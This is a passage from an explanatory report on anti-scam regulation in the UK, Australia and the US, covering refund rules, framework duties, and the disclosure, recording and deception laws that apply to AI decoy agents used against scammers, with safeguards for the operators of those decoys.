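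The rule probably contributed to the fall in fraud, but how much is uncertain. It applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics sees some evidence that the rule worked in the fact that losses fell most at the companies with the highest fraud rates. But companies tend to improve somewhat after an unusually bad year, even without a new rule.

The first-year figures also leave out many long investment scams, because victims may take months to realise what happened. Automated conversation could help criminals most with these scams. The rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, payments between a customer's own accounts, so a victim of a pig butchering scam who first moves money to an exchange may get nothing back. The rule doesn't cover international payments either, and fraud involving them has risen, though by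 less than domestic fraud has fallen.

Companies refunded between 21% and 94% of scam losses, although inconsistent records explain some of the gap. Stricter checks caused more delays and questions for some customers, mainly suspected mules, people making risky payments and people the bank considered vulnerable. A rule that protects one victim can therefore delay payments for another whose account criminals have used.

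The costs fall on payment companies, even though many scams begin on social media or by phone. The PSR called on technology and phone companies to help. The UK's Online Safety Act puts some duties on large platforms, but the Act's rules on fraudulent advertising won't be enforced until at least 2027, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

### Australia's duties for three industries

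Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will make banks, phone companies and digital platforms responsible for working to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The Treasury announced on 28 May that these would be the first industries under the framework (Australian Treasury, 2026). Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027 and more should follow by the end of that year, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide by ASIC, which will supervise banks under the scheme.

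Those dates might still be delayed. Australia's national auditor, ANAO, found that the Treasury had recorded 15 major delays by March 2026. The government has since published a first set of rules, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), which mainly covers definitions and exemptions.

A company that fails in its duties could face a penalty of up to A$50 million per breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and victims could sue for damages. Unlike in the UK, a victim would generally need to show that the company had failed in its duties. Draft rules from May 2026 proposed an exception for verified losses below A$3,000, which companies would refund automatically without a full investigation. This would spare people with small losses a long dispute, but it could attract automated false claims just under the limit.

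The framework gives phone companies and platforms a much stronger reason to automate. They handle too many calls and messages for people to check, and they can show that they are disrupting scams by diverting suspected scam calls to decoys, as TPG does. Missing a scam could be very expensive for them, while blocking an honest caller may cost them little.

The law increases this imbalance in one respect. A company that blocks suspicious activity in good faith while it investigates is protected from civil lawsuits for up to 28 days. The action must be proportionate, and the company must promptly reverse it if the activity turns out to be legitimate. Even a few days with a blocked number could be costly for a small business.

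### AI voices, disclosure and recording

The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers therefore need prior consent to use one in most non-emergency calls to mobile phones and in many calls to homes. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately.

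The FCC's ruling mainly restrains honest businesses by discouraging them from automating calls to people who haven't agreed to receive them. Criminals already break more serious laws, but the ruling makes it easier for authorities to act against them and the companies that help them. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation in private lawsuits, so the ruling's effect in those cases is less certain.

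Decoys and screening agents that only answer calls don't make the calls that this law restricts. A decoy that phones suspected scammers with an AI voice faces more legal risk, particularly if it reaches the owner of a spoofed number. Other laws affect decoys differently.

| Law | Main requirement | Effect on decoy agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that talk to people must let them know it, unless this is obvious | Exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime; a private company's decoy may not qualify |
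| California's bot disclosure law | Nobody may hide that an online account is a bot in order to deceive someone into a sale or influence a vote | Probably doesn't cover a decoy that only seeks information |
| US federal wiretap law | Recording a call is generally legal if one party consents | Allows recording if the decoy's operator counts as a party |
| California's recording law | Everyone must consent to the recording of a confidential call | The operator may have to announce the recording |
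| Australia's interception law | Nobody may record a call on its way through the network without the caller's knowledge, with some exceptions | Matters most to phone companies that divert calls |

Disclosure laws protect people who would want to know that they are talking to a machine, including an honest caller who reaches a decoy by mistake. But disclosure would defeat the decoy's purpose, while a scam agent would ignore the law. The EU's exemption may therefore encourage defenders to work with the police, whose legal authority is clearer. Technical rules could also hinder defenders more than scammers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* recommends stronger requirements for AI models to disclose that they are AI. These would help potential victims, but they would also stop defenders from using those models as decoys. Both defenders and scammers could switch to freely downloadable models without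 the restriction.

Recording laws mainly protect callers. Under these laws, using decoys with their own phone numbers carries less legal risk than diverting calls, because a company that answers its own number is more clearly a party to the conversation. When a phone company diverts a call meant for a customer, the caller never chose to talk to the company or its supplier. A recorded notice at the start of the call would reduce the legal risk and warn honest callers, but some scammers would hang up.

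No general law forbids lying to a scammer. In England, for example, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. Pretending to be a lonely engineer to learn an account number doesn't clearly meet that test. But breaking into the scammer's computer would usually be illegal, and forging a bank receipt could be. Siadati and colleagues state that the company behind their decoy system complied with US law, but they don't say which laws it considered.

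Siadati and colleagues also cite advice that decoy operators should avoid entrapment. In US law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom government agents induced to commit a crime, so it doesn't normally apply to a private company acting alone, though it could if the police directed the decoy. Private companies therefore have more freedom than the police, which may push the work towards them, but people whom a decoy deceives by mistake have less protection.

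### Safeguards for deployers

The most useful safeguard is to confirm that the other party is a scammer before the decoy says much. Waiting for an unsolicited message helps, but it can't rule out a wrong number. A second sign, such as a link to a fake investment site or a request that matches a known script, would make a mistake much less likely. Email decoys could write only to the reply address given in a scam message, since the account that sent it may have been hijacked from somebody else.

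Human review can catch what these checks miss. Operators who can't review every message, as in the email study, should at least have a person check whether to engage a new contact and whether to report an account. A mistake between those decisions usually wastes a conversation, while a wrongful report could lock someone out of their money.

Operators can also limit what a decoy may say or do. Chatterbox never pursues someone who has stopped writing, which protects honest people and causes workers less trouble. A decoy that leaves once it has a working account number takes up less of a worker's time than one that stays to waste it. Insults and mockery add nothing to an investigation and may reach someone who is being forced to work there. If someone writes that they are a prisoner, a human should take over from the decoy and contact an anti-trafficking organisation, without alerting managers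 who may be reading the chat.

Information from decoys can also put trafficked workers at risk of prosecution. In June 2025, two bodies of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued guidance against punishing people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. Authorities have not always followed this principle. Thai organisations told OHCHR that they had helped some 34 survivors who were arrested and detained after leaving scam centres, and a court cleared eight of them in July 2025. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* recommends legal immunity and support for such workers. Defenders can reduce the risk by giving police the accounts and websites that a compound uses, and by warning them that the person who wrote the scam messages may have been forced to do so.

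People need a way to appeal when a system wrongly flags them. A UK bank customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In Australia, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) will handle complaints against banks, phone companies and platforms under the new framework. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that AFCA is preparing to start in March 2027. A single complaints body for all three industries should help scam victims, who might otherwise have to work out which company was at fault.

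A person whose number a scammer has spoofed may have no way to appeal. They may not be a customer of the company that flagged the number, and they may never learn why their calls don't get through. Mistakes can also spread. If a decoy's operator wrongly reports an account to one bank, which shares the report with ten others, a successful appeal to the first bank won't automatically clear the account at the rest. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

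Shared reports need to include their source and date, so that a bank that corrects a mistake can notify everyone who received the report. Reports about phone numbers should also expire unless new evidence arrives, because scammers change numbers often and the next person to use one may be honest.
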